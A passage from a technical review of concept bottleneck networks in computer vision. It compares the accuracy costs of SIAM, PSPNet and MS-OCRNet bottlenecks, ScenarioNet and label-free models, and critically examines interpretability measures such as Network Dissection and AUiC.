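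| Attributes in the group | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| climbing, natural, rugged scene | +2.29 |
| metal, natural light, man-made | −2.14 |
| vacationing or touring, climbing, diving, swimming, warm, natural | +1.21 |
| shingles, brick, natural light, man-made | −0.98 |
| climbing, rock or stone, ice, snow, natural, rugged scene | +0.86 |
| driving, transporting, asphalt, glossy, matte | −0.84 |
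| constructing or building, wire, metal, rusty, man-made | −0.62 |
| climbing, ice, snow, cold | +0.52 |
| diving, swimming, bathing, waves or surf, ocean | +0.50 |

A photograph of a snowy mountain can activate the first, fifth and eighth rows at once, which would bring its rating to 4.43 + 2.29 + 0.86 + 0.52 = 8.10. The model rated one such photograph 7.8, and people rated it 9.43.

Marcos and colleagues consider the groups coherent, and most of them are easy to recognise. Some are odd if read as requiring every attribute at once. A photograph that suggests climbing, diving and swimming together is hard to picture, and "glossy" and "matte" describe opposite surfaces, although one image can contain both. Such a group probably detects a kind of place, perhaps a rocky coast or a busy road, for which all the attributes have moderately high probabilities.

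The table also shows that diving and swimming count for more in natural, climbable surroundings than with waves alone. But no attribute appears both in a group that raises the rating and in one that lowers it. Among these nine groups, context therefore changes how strongly an attribute counts but never reverses its effect, even though the design was meant partly to let the model treat a road differently in different surroundings.

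### Results of the contextual bottleneck

Marcos and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 27,000 ScenicOrNot images kept out of training, using root mean square error (RMSE) and Kendall's τ. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, in rating points. Kendall's τ measures only how well the model orders the images. It is the share of image pairs that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

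| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.645 | 0.580 | 0.603 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| RMSE | 0.940 | 1.111 | 1.037 | 1.018 | 1.019 |

With K = 5, the bottleneck orders about 80% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties, compared with 82% for the ordinary network, and its RMSE is 8% higher. More groups don't help, and a single group is too few because it restricts every rating to between 2.29 and 6.72. Before the final stage of training, τ was only 0.468. Attribute detection was almost as good as in a network trained on attributes alone, with an average precision of 0.601 on SUN images against 0.610.

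The loss in τ is about the same as SIAM's, so letting attributes interact didn't make the ratings noticeably more accurate than a linear sum, at least on this task. It did make the explanations shorter, since SIAM needs many more attributes with non-zero contributions to reach a given τ.

A further test used 1.7 million outdoor photographs from Flickr, which have no human ratings. Marcos and colleagues averaged the predictions within each cell of a grid over Great Britain and compared them with the ScenicOrNot averages for the same cells. On a 50×50 grid, the bottleneck had an RMSE of 0.679 and the ordinary network 0.749. On a 5,000×5,000 grid, the figures were 1.497 and 1.528. The bottleneck's τ was lower on all three grids they tried, but by less than 0.01. They suggest that the ordinary network's advantage on ScenicOrNot may come partly from overfitting to peculiarities of that collection.

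The Flickr result is not enough to show equal accuracy, because averaging over a cell hides errors on individual photographs. The supplement also describes the bottleneck's map of London as visibly more conservative, and predictions closer to the average tend to have a lower RMSE when the comparison values are noisy, even if they rank places no better.

The group maps are easier to check against known geography. The driving group was most active around London's airports and Victoria station, and the construction group was most active around building sites at Nine Elms and on the Greenwich Peninsula. Across the country, the mountain groups matched bare rock on a land-cover map, and the man-made groups matched towns. The maps were compared by eye because the ScenicOrNot images had no labels for the 102 attributes.

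The bottleneck made large errors on two photographs. It rated a boat scene too low because of its man-made and transport attributes, and it rated a rugged scene with graffiti too high because no attribute covers graffiti. The missing attributes explain why the bottleneck couldn't do better, but the ordinary network, which doesn't have that restriction, also made large errors on both. It gave the boat scene 3.66 where people gave 7.17, and the graffiti scene 6.65 where people gave 2.11.

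### Later downstream designs

More recent models continue to look for something between a weighted sum and a deep network. Vemuri and colleagues feed pairs of concepts into logic gates and then use a linear layer to combine the gates' outputs. Each gate learns which of 16 operations suits its pair, such as AND, IMPLIES or exclusive OR. For concept values a and b, the exclusive OR becomes a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and which ordinary training can handle. Their comparison of classifiers on top of named concepts gives these accuracies, in per cent:

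| Downstream part | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Several non-linear layers | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
| Logic gates | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |

The extra non-linear layers helped a great deal on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 everyday classes, but made the bird classifier worse, so adding depth after the bottleneck doesn't reliably improve accuracy. The gates did better on all three datasets, although choosing the concept pairs at random worked as well as learning them. A rule in one of these explanations may be only one of many that would have worked equally well.

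*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) also uses the two-layer design of groups followed by classes, but for a different reason. Its concept scores come from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and are often hard to separate. For example, the score for a cat's tail is high even in pictures that show only the face, because it rises and falls with the scores for hair and muzzle. The model merges such concepts into groups, typically eight. Each group's value is a weighted sum of the individual concept scores, the smaller score in each pair (a soft AND) and the larger score in each pair (a soft OR). In a model that distinguishes cats, dogs and cars, one group combined ear, muzzle and torso, and another combined bodywork, licence plate and engine.

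Eight groups were far too few for 200 bird species. Accuracy was 34%, about the same as the best competing method with eight units. The number of concept pairs also grows quickly. With 226 bird concepts, each group has 51,076 weights before training drives most of them towards zero. Because no weight can be negative, an explanation can include only concepts that are present. A group cannot represent the absence of ears, for example, even though that may help the model recognise a car.

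## How much accuracy the bottlenecks cost

A network with a semantic bottleneck differs from the original network in three ways. One layer is much narrower, each channel in that layer is tied to a named concept, and some of the other layers have had extra training. Each change can lower accuracy, though extra training can also raise it. Comparing the accuracy of the two networks shows only the combined effect of the three changes.

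Controls can separate the effects of retraining, narrowing and naming. Training the host for longer without a bottleneck shows the effect of retraining. Inserting an equally narrow layer without concept labels adds the effect of narrowing, and any remaining difference is the effect of naming. Koh and colleagues found that removing an unnamed bottleneck from their standard model didn't significantly change its error, so narrowing alone had little effect. None of the early segmentation and scene papers has every control, but most have at least one.

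### Six positions in PSPNet

Losch and colleagues tested all six placements on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, with 70 named channels for each. They also tested the original PSPNet and a copy trained for another 10,000 steps, the same number they used to retrain the bottleneck networks.

| Version | mIoU | Compared with original | Compared with retrained | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
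| Original PSPNet | 78.5 | | +2.3 | 95.2 |
| Retrained, no bottleneck | 76.2 | −2.3 | | 95.6 |
| Block 1 | 74.4 | −4.1 | −1.8 | 95.5 |
| Block 2 | 74.7 | −3.8 | −1.5 | 95.5 |
| Block 3 | 73.1 | −5.4 | −3.1 | 95.1 |
| Block 4 | 76.2 | −2.3 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| Pyramid | 72.8 | −5.7 | −3.4 | 94.7 |
| Penultimate | 65.1 | −13.4 | −11.1 | 94.3 |

How much accuracy the best version, block 4, loses depends on the metric and on which PSPNet it is compared with. Its mIoU is 2.3 points lower than the original PSPNet's and equal to the retrained one's. Its pixel accuracy is 0.3 points higher than the original's and 0.1 points lower than the retrained one's.

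The retrained network is the better baseline for measuring the effect of the bottleneck itself, because it had the same extra training as the bottleneck network. An engineer choosing a network for a car would instead compare the bottleneck network with the original, which scores 78.5 mIoU and needs no retraining. The engineer would give up 2.3 points for the named channels, whatever the cause. Losch and colleagues attribute the drop to the cross-entropy objective, though their smaller crops and the missing auxiliary classifier may have contributed.

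Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with depth. The block 1 version beats the pyramid version by 1.6 points, although its detectors each cover only a tiny patch of the photograph. The original layer at block 1 is already narrow, and the layers after it, which make up almost the whole network, can rebuild the features the task requires. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the channels detect what they are named after.

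The penultimate version lost 11 to 13 points of mIoU but only about one point of pixel accuracy, so the new errors must fall mostly on classes with few pixels. A mean loss of 13.4 points over 19 classes totals 255 points of IoU, about the same as if four classes had dropped from 64% to zero.

Narrowing can't explain that loss. In the original network, the last layer multiplies 512 features x by a table of weights with 19 rows, one for each class. An unnamed layer of 70 channels could compute those 19 scores itself, pass them on unchanged and have 51 channels to spare. With named channels, the class scores are

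U(Wx + b) + d

where W and b belong to the frozen concept detectors, and retraining can change only U and d. The weights of every class must then be a combination of the 70 rows of W, which Losch and colleagues had fitted to wheels, skin and metal in other photographs. Nearly all of the loss at this position must therefore come from naming.

### From 377 concepts to 6

Losch and colleagues also kept the bottleneck after the pyramid module and shortened the concept list by hand.

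| Concepts | Parts | Materials | mIoU | Compared with retrained | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | 351 | 26 | 76.4 | +0.2 | 95.7 |
| 162 | 144 | 18 | 76.0 | −0.2 | 95.7 |
| 70 | 59 | 11 | 72.8 | −3.4 | 94.3 |
| 36 | 30 | 6 | 65.1 | −11.1 | 93.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 26.0 | −50.2 | 82.1 |

(The 70-concept network appears in both tables with the same mIoU but different pixel accuracies, 94.7 and 94.3. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

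With all 377 concepts, the network scores slightly above the retrained baseline, though still 2.1 points below the original. Named channels at this position can therefore cause almost no loss of accuracy if there are enough of them. The loss per concept removed grows quickly as the list shrinks, from about 0.002 points of mIoU between 377 and 162 concepts to about 1.3 points between 36 and 6.

With 36 concepts, pixel accuracy is still 93.3%, but mIoU is 11 points below the retrained baseline. Losch and colleagues call the performance "fairly robust" to the number of concepts and see a drastic drop only at six. That description fits pixel accuracy better than mIoU.

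Cutting the list from 162 concepts to 70 lowered the score by 3.2 points, which is odd because the removed concepts had to do with animals and should matter little on German streets. The extra channels were evidently useful for something other than finding animals. Each shorter list has both fewer channels and fewer named concepts, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this series.

### Reruns on two networks

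For the journal version, Losch and colleagues trained their own baselines for 200 passes over the Cityscapes training images, using the full crop size of 713 pixels. Their PSPNet reached an mIoU of 77.6, close to the official 78.4. They then inserted the same 70 named channels into this PSPNet and into MS-OCRNet.

| Bottleneck after | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 77.6 | 79.6 |
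| Stage 3 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Stage 4 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| Stage 5 | | 77.3 |
| Pyramid | 74.7 | |

The result at stage 4 of PSPNet (block 4 in the 2019 paper) held up, with a loss of only 0.2 points, and this time extra training had not weakened the baseline. MS-OCRNet lost 1.8 points at stage 4, more than at stage 3, so the very small loss at stage 4 may be peculiar to PSPNet.

All three PSPNet placements scored 1.2 to 3.3 points higher than in 2019, with the same concepts and the same kind of layer, so training details alone can matter as much as the bottleneck. In another experiment, cutting the batch size from 16 images to 4 lowered the baseline, which has no bottleneck, from 77.6 to 76.2. Differences of a few tenths of a point between placements therefore mean little.

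The reruns do not isolate the effect of retraining, because the downstream layers of the bottleneck networks were trained for 60 more passes over Cityscapes and the baselines were not. The MS-OCRNet baseline is also well below that network's best published score of 85.1, which required more data and longer training. It is unknown whether a network with a bottleneck of 70 named channels could score that high.

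### A narrow layer without names

The journal version also contains a bottleneck that needs no concept labels. It too is a 1×1 convolution with few outputs, but the output in each group of channels should be one-hot, meaning that at each position one channel is 1 and the others are 0.

Argmax, which picks the largest channel and sets the others to zero, would produce this directly. But training works by making small changes to the weights and following the effect on the error, and a small change usually leaves the winning channel the same. Losch and colleagues therefore started with a softmax, which responds smoothly, and sharpened it during training. They divided the channel values x by a temperature T:

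σ_T(x) = σ(x / T)

Lowering T exaggerates the differences between channels. Suppose three channels have the values 2, 1.5 and 0. At T = 1 the softmax gives them 57%, 35% and 8%. At T = 0.36 the shares are about 80%, 20% and 0.3%, and at T = 0.01 the first channel has practically everything. The temperature fell from 1 to 0.01 according to

Tₜ = 0.01 + 0.99 · (1 − t/τ)¹⁰

where t is the training step and τ is the length of the schedule. The high power makes the fall rapid, so T is already near 0.36 after a tenth of the schedule. (The printed formula has the starting temperature where the final one belongs, and would end at 1.) This gradual lowering is called temperature annealing. The bottleneck and all the downstream layers learned together from the Cityscapes labels, and argmax replaced the softmax once training was over.

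Losch and colleagues compared annealing with a simpler method that keeps T at 1 and penalises the entropy of the softmax, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its shares. With four groups of 50 channels after stage 3, the penalised network scored 74.0 with the softmax but only 36.7 with argmax, because it still spread information over many channels. The annealed network fell only from 74.7 to 73.3 when argmax replaced the softmax, so a single active channel per group carried nearly all the information that later layers used.

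Here are the best annealed versions at each position, with their difference from the 70 named channels:

| Network and position | Groups × channels | Channels ever active | mIoU | Compared with named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 60 | 73.3 | −3.1 |
| PSPNet, stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 14 | 75.5 | −1.9 |
| PSPNet, pyramid | 1 × 50 | 40 | 77.5 | +2.8 |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 48 | 77.4 | −0.8 |
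| MS-OCRNet, stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 11 | 77.5 | −0.3 |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 5 | 2 × 50 | 23 | 78.0 | +0.7 |

After the pyramid module, PSPNet can apparently replace 4,096 graded numbers at each position with a choice among 40 active channels and lose only 0.1 points. Narrowing earlier in the network can lower the score much more. In a sweep over group sizes with the smaller batch, the best one-hot layers after stage 3 stayed well below the 76.2 baseline, with one group of 50 channels scoring 61.8 and three groups of 20 scoring 68.7. Layers after stage 4 and the pyramid module reached the baseline with about 50 channels in total.

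The last column of the table reflects more than the effect of naming, because the unnamed layers are also limited to one-hot groups. A one-hot group of 50 channels can distinguish 50 cases at a position, while 70 graded values can distinguish vastly more. Named channels need those graded values. When Losch and colleagues put a softmax on the named layer's output, its score fell from 74.7 to 43.0. The one-hot limit probably explains why the unnamed layers do worse at the early positions. After the pyramid module, they score 2.8 points higher than the named layer despite that limit, so the conditions attached to the named channels lower the score there by at least that much.

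The named and unnamed channels differed in more than their names. The named detectors were trained on Broden+ photographs and then frozen, while the unnamed channels were trained on the street scenes. Losch and colleagues also excluded Cityscapes classes from the named channels, whereas an unnamed channel could become a car detector. With 40 active channels and 19 classes, there are enough unnamed channels for each class to have its own.

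### ScenarioNet and a reduced VGG-16

Whole-image tasks demand less detail from a bottleneck, and Bucher and colleagues report very good classification even from sentences. Daniels and Metaxas (2018), in *Scenarios*, a further paper on ScenarioNet, measured its cost on three sets of scene photographs. They used 15 scene classes from SUN RGB-D, 31 from ADE20K and all 67 indoor classes of MIT67. ScenarioNet had 25 scenarios for SUN RGB-D and 70 for each of the others. Their controls include a VGG-16 whose last feature layer they shrank to the same width, without giving the channels any meaning. Accuracies are in per cent:

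| Network | Features for the classifier | SUN RGB-D | ADE20K | MIT67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,096, unnamed | 53.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16 with average pooling | 512, unnamed | 48.6 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Reduced VGG-16 | 25 or 70, unnamed | 45.8 | 78.7 | 72.2 |
| ScenarioNet | 25 or 70 scenarios | 52.0 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 object detectors | 55, 193 or 166 objects | 48.3 | 72.6 | 61.9 |

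Daniels and Metaxas write that ScenarioNet tends to fall short of VGG-16 by "about 1-2%". The gap is 1.1 points on SUN RGB-D and 1.5 on ADE20K, but 6.7 on MIT67. The ADE20K gap amounts to about 12 of 775 test images and could be chance, but the MIT67 gap amounts to about 90 of 1,340, which is probably too many to be chance.

They attribute the MIT67 result to poor object labels, which covered only about a fifth of the training images and were noisy and unevenly spread over the classes. The reduced VGG-16 casts some doubt on this, because it needed no object labels and learned from the full training set but did no better. The narrow layer may be the larger problem. The pooled version, with 512 unnamed features, lost only 1.3 points.

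ScenarioNet did at least as well as the reduced VGG-16 on all three datasets, and 6.2 points better on SUN RGB-D. By this control, naming the channels improved accuracy. Daniels and Metaxas suggest that the object groups guide training towards a good solution, while the reduced network gets stuck in a worse one. This is plausible because 25 channels are more than enough to represent 15 class scores, so the reduced network's loss of accuracy can't be due simply to a lack of capacity. But ScenarioNet also had object labels to learn from, a different pooling layer and a training schedule in several stages, any of which could account for part of the gain.

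The object detectors in the last row were much less accurate than ScenarioNet, although they had more channels, with equally clear names. Daniels and Metaxas trained the detectors to recognise objects and then fitted a logistic regression to their outputs. ScenarioNet's final training stage adjusted the scenarios and the scene classifier together, which Daniels and Metaxas give as part of the reason for its advantage.

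### Frozen and unfrozen attributes in SIAM

To test the effect of joint training, Marcos and colleagues compared SIAM with two other models on 30,000 ScenicOrNot images. One was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained only to predict the ratings, and the other was a version of SIAM whose attribute detectors they froze before fitting the templates.

| | RMSE | Kendall's τ | Attribute precision on SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
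| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.987 | 0.640 | |
| SIAM, trained jointly | 1.01 | 0.607 | 0.418 |
| SIAM, detectors frozen | 1.24 | 0.496 | 0.331 |

The jointly trained version has an RMSE only 2.3% higher than the ordinary network, and the share of image pairs it ranks in the right order, ignoring ties, falls from about 82% to 80%. The ordinary network is a fair baseline because its τ is within the range of 0.62 to 0.65 that earlier deep networks reached on such ratings. With frozen detectors, the RMSE is about 25% higher than the baseline, and only 75% of pairs are in the right order.

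There is no unnamed layer of 33 maps to compare with, but one is hardly needed, because the output is a single number and an unnamed layer could use one map to carry it. SIAM's loss of accuracy, like that of the penultimate segmentation network, therefore comes from requiring the maps to represent named concepts.

The penultimate version of PSPNet, the VGG-16 object detectors and the frozen SIAM had three of the largest accuracy losses so far. In each, the concept detectors were fixed before training on the main task began, and only a weighted sum followed them. The block 4 version of PSPNet also had frozen detectors, but several trainable stages followed them. The unfrozen SIAM and ScenarioNet had only a weighted sum after their concepts, but the concepts could adapt to the task. A bottleneck seems to need either adaptable concepts or several trainable stages after them to stay close to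 its host network's accuracy.

In SIAM, attribute precision rose from 0.331 to 0.418 after the joint stage, although adapting the concepts could have made them match their names less closely. Marcos and colleagues infer that predicting attributes and predicting ratings help each other. However, the joint stage also gave the detectors more training on attributes, and the two effects can only be separated by testing a version with the same extra training and no ratings.

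In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), joint training of a bird classifier increased the species accuracy of a linear classifier using the concept scores from 43% to 55%, but reduced the accuracy of the concepts themselves from 90.4% to 70.6%. Joint training therefore does not always produce the gain seen in SIAM.

### Scene recognition on Places365

Later bottlenecks mostly do not use human-made concept labels. Much of the work on scenes uses Places365, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 365 scene classes. On this dataset, the loss in accuracy ranges from zero to about 14 points.

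In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list the features of each class and the things usually found near it. Filtering left 2,202 concepts. They trained one channel per concept to follow CLIP's scores for the concept's name, then fitted a classifier that uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class. Its accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 48.6% for the unconstrained ResNet-50.

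As with PSPNet, whether the bottleneck loses or gains accuracy depends on the baseline. It scores 4.9 points below the ordinary network but 5.2 points above a classifier that uses the raw features with equally few weights per class, which reached only 38.5%. If the reader is to see only about 30 reasons per class, named concepts are a better choice than raw features. The named concepts also have an advantage that Losch and colleagues withheld from their own channels, because GPT-3 was given the output classes when it listed the concepts.

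Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the accuracy loss measured for such models can be misleadingly small. If the concept layer and the classifier are both linear, their weights W_c and W_f multiply into a single matrix, W_f W_c, and the model can amount to an ordinary linear classifier. The penultimate PSPNet had the same linear form, but its concepts still restricted it because 70 fixed detectors cover only a small part of a 512-dimensional feature space. With 2,202 concepts and the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the concept layer may exclude nothing, which would leave the limit on weights per class as the main restriction.

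Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that the two tables can't merge. On Places365, their ResNet-50 bottleneck scored 33.6%, compared with 47.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. Distillation, which trains the bottleneck to match the unconstrained classifier's class scores as well as the correct labels, raised the accuracy to 35.4%, still 11.9 points below the linear classifier.

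They also report 54.6% accuracy on Places365 and compare it with Oikarinen and colleagues' 43.7%. Most of that difference could come from the underlying image network, since the 54.6% model uses a much stronger one, Perception Encoder. Judging how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy would require the same network's score without it.

The best recent results come from models that discover their concepts and name them afterwards. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features for small image patches. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each patch's features from a long list of channels, only about 12 of which are active at once. They then gave each channel the closest name from a vocabulary.

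| Places365 model | Image network | Names | Accuracy | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | chosen first | 43.7 | 48.6 |
| The same method, listed by Wittenmayer and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | chosen first | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Tapli and colleagues, with distillation | ResNet-50 | chosen first | 35.4 | 47.3 |
| CFM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | added afterwards | 55.4 | 55.1 |

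The method of Oikarinen and colleagues loses between four and five points of accuracy with either image network. CFM loses none on scenes, but on ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs, it scored 78.9% against 80.2% for the linear classifier. CFM has 8,192 channels, far more than the 512 numbers in CLIP's image embedding. It limits only how many channels are active in a patch, and the names had no part in training. By the definition used here it isn't a semantic bottleneck, and its score doesn't show that a model can use channels named in advance without losing accuracy.

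*Show and Tell* (2025) is closer to the 2019 design. It uses a single 1×1 convolution to turn an image network's features into concept maps, and learns the concepts from CLIP instead of from labelled parts. Wittenmayer and colleagues list its Places365 accuracy as 49.4%. It builds on a ResNet-50, so the 55.1% baseline doesn't apply. If it started from the same weights as Oikarinen and colleagues' model, it would be slightly ahead of their unconstrained 48.6%.

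Outside scene recognition, *AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching the accuracy of an unconstrained teacher network on six image datasets without human concept labels. On five of the datasets, the method needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the same autoencoder channels.

### Segmentation since the early networks

CFM can also segment images without training on labelled pixels. It rebuilds each patch's features from the patch's active concepts and compares them with CLIP's text features for class names such as "road". On Cityscapes, Wittenmayer and colleagues report an mIoU of 38.5 for CFM, compared with 39.4 for CLIP-DINOiser, the network that supplies the patch features. On ADE20K, CFM scores 20.7 and CLIP-DINOiser 20.5, and their averages over eight benchmarks are 41.3 and 41.4.

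CFM loses very little accuracy compared with its baseline, but the test differs from the one used for PSPNet. On Cityscapes, both CFM and its baseline score about half as high as a network trained on the 19 classes. The comparison therefore shows that the autoencoder keeps the information needed for a fairly rough segmentation, but not that the concepts could support an mIoU in the high seventies.

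Segmentation networks trained on labelled pixels have tended to use prototypes, which are learned examples of image patches, instead of named concepts. A reader has to look at a prototype to work out what it represents. *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a network with 252 prototypes for Cityscapes. The network beat an earlier prototype network by about 1.5 points of mIoU on Cityscapes and by 4 points on ADE20K. On ADE20K it also beat DeepLabv2, its unconstrained counterpart.

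That success doesn't extend to every dataset. According to *PiPS* (2026), building prototypes into the network noticeably lowers the accuracy of DeepLabv2 on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. PiPS keeps all the accuracy of its host network, DeepLabv3, because it adds prototype explanations after training without changing the predictions. DeepLabv3 can still use information that no prototype represents, which a bottleneck would prevent.

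## Whether each channel detects what its name says

A channel is named after the label that researchers trained it on. Even a well-trained channel may not detect what its name says in the images where people use the network, since researchers trained both PSPNet's part channels and SIAM's attributes on other photo collections. The direct way to check is to label some of the new images and compare the labels with the channels' outputs.

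### Network Dissection's scoring rule

The usual comparison treats a channel as a crude segmentation network. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) run every Broden image through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold. For each concept, they divide the total overlap between marked and labelled pixels by the total union, over the whole dataset except images with no labels of that kind. If the highest of these IoUs is above 0.04, they count the channel as a detector of that concept.

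Online raters also judged whether the resulting names fitted the image patches that activated each channel most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some disagreements between the automatic and human names are only differences in description. For example, the rule called one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

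Losch and colleagues consider an IoU threshold of 0.04 too low. Marking a fixed 0.5% of pixels also causes problems. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, even a perfect detector can mark only a twentieth of them, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.05. The rule also works poorly for channels that only output 0 or 1, like those of the unsupervised bottleneck. In one layer, it assigned concepts to 4 of 25 such channels, while Losch and colleagues' replacement assigned concepts to 20.

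Plain IoU also favours large concepts. In Broden, "hair" covers 94 pixels per image on average, while "painted" covers 1,088. A few stray pixels can therefore sharply lower the score for "hair" but hardly affect the score for "painted". By plain IoU, the best matches for a channel trained on hair were "torso" at 0.07 and "painted" at 0.06.

### The AUiC measure

The replacement is the area under the inspectability curve, or AUiC. Its first step is to try many thresholds for each pair of channel and concept and keep the best one. The score for a threshold is a balanced mIoU, which gives the concept and its background equal weight:

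m = ½ (IoU of the concept + IoU of everything else)

When a concept covers few pixels, a balanced score m near 0.5 is almost no evidence that the channel detects it. Suppose 4 of 100 pixels are hair, and the channel marks 6 pixels, 3 of them correctly. The IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, for hair and 93/97, or 0.96, for the background, so m, the mean of the two, is 0.69. If the channel marked nothing, the IoUs would be 0 and 0.96, and m would be 0.48.

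Each channel keeps only its best-matching concept. The AUiC then asks what share of the K channels score at least ξ, for every ξ from 0.5 to 1, and doubles the area under that curve:

AUiC = (2/K) ∫ (number of channels with m ≥ ξ) dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1

This is equivalent to giving each channel 2(m − 0.5) points, or none if m is below 0.5, and taking the average. Three channels with m values of 0.53, 0.57 and 0.80 get 0.06, 0.14 and 0.60 points. Their AUiC is 0.27, and three quarters of it comes from the third channel.

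The AUiC formula doesn't use the channel's name, so a channel called "skin" that reliably marked roads would raise the score as much as one that marked skin. The measure shows whether channels detect nameable concepts, but checking whether those concepts fit the channels' names requires looking at the best matches separately. The scores are also somewhat too high, because the same images are used to choose the threshold and the concept and to compute the result.

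### Results on three sets of labels

Losch and colleagues measured the AUiC with 729 Broden concepts, the 19 Cityscapes classes and a new set of labels called Cityscapes-Parts. To make Cityscapes-Parts, they randomly picked 100 Cityscapes images from outside the test set and outlined everything in them using 40 part labels, such as "person/arm", "vehicle/wheel" and "building/window". All but three labels occur in more than 10 images.

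The named channels scored higher than the host network's own channels on all three sets and at every position. On Broden, they raised the AUiC from under 0.05 to at most 0.2, in the later layers. That is a large relative gain, but an AUiC of 0.2 corresponds to an average m of about 0.6. For a small concept with a background IoU close to 1, this means the channel's overlap with the concept is only about 20%. Broden is also an easier test, because the detectors learned from a cleaned-up version of it.

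The unsupervised channels reached about 0.6 on the Cityscapes classes, up from 0.05 after stage 4 and from 0.1 in the later layers. They matched parts much less well. Losch and colleagues conclude that letting the network choose its own concepts is much more effective than imposing them. The comparison is uneven, though, because they had deliberately excluded the output classes from the named vocabulary, reasoning that a "car" channel would explain little.

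With the bottleneck placed after stage 3, only the named channels improved on the host network. Unsupervised training seems unable to produce single-channel concepts that early, perhaps because information there has to be spread over many channels.

Maps of the 20 best-aligned channels in MS-OCRNet suggest that network depth has a similar effect there. The named channels after stage 5 separate car wheels from bicycle wheels and legs from torsos, while those after stage 4 look only slightly more orderly than the host network's channels.

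### Stability

The best threshold is used only for measurement. The downstream layers receive the raw values, including weak responses below the threshold. Losch and colleagues therefore added a stability score, which replaces each channel's best m with its average over all thresholds and divides the resulting area by the AUiC. For a single channel with a best m of 0.80 and an average of 0.53, the resulting area is 0.06 and the AUiC is 0.60, so the stability is 0.10.

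These are the scores for PSPNet, averaged over the three sets of labels:

| Layer | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host network | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Plain narrow layer | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Named channels | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Unsupervised channels | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The near-perfect scores in the last row follow almost directly from the design. If a channel is always 0 or 1, every threshold in between marks the same pixels. Stability therefore gives no independent evidence that those channels mean anything.

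In the third row, after the pyramid module, the named channels are no more stable than the thousands of unnamed ones they replaced. A channel may respond most strongly to wheels and still respond weakly to many other things. Applying a softmax to the named channels raised their stability to 0.20 but cut their AUiC to 0.07, about a third of its previous value, so forcing the channels to compete did not make them better detectors.

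### Hair, eyes and arms

Losch and colleagues published the two best Broden matches for four of the named channels after PSPNet's pyramid module:

| Trained on | Best match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Person's hair | person (0.57) | hair (0.55) |
| Lamp shade | shade (0.58) | lamp (0.53) |
| Person's foot | person (0.53) | foot (0.53) |
| Wood | wood (0.53) | floor (0.52) |

They regard these matches as consistent with the training labels, and the right concept appears in every row. But Broden has a label for "hair", and the hair channel still matched "person" slightly better. The hair channel's score of 0.55 for hair implies an IoU of at least 0.10 with hair, and probably not much more. The wood channel matched "wood" better than "floor" by only 0.01. When the hair channel activates, an engineer can be fairly sure that a person is there, but can't rely on the active region being hair.

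In MS-OCRNet, tested on Cityscapes-Parts, the channels trained on "eye" and "ear" both matched "head", and the channel trained on "back" matched "torso". Cityscapes-Parts has no labels for eyes, ears or backs, so these channels matched the closest labels available. A missing label doesn't explain the arm channel's result, because "arm" was among the 40 labels, yet the channel's best match was apparently "torso".

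None of the 40 labels in the street test is a material, so the test can't directly check whether the "skin", "metal" or "rubber" channels work on street scenes. All wheels share one label, so it also can't show whether the van-wheel channel responds to vans rather than cars. The exact names of many of the 70 channels can be checked only on Broden, whose pictures are of other things.

### SIAM's attributes

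SIAM's attributes apply to whole images, so Marcos and colleagues scored them by average precision. This metric ranks the images by an attribute's predicted probability and measures how consistently images with the attribute rank above those without it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of images with the attribute. Joint training raised this score from 0.331 to 0.418 on SUN images.

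To test the attributes on landscapes, four people labelled 90 ScenicOrNot images, ten from each one-point band of ratings. SIAM scored 0.501 on these images, and the version with frozen detectors scored 0.449. The annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.496. Marcos and colleagues infer that the attributes can be trusted on landscapes, although no landscape images had attribute labels during training.

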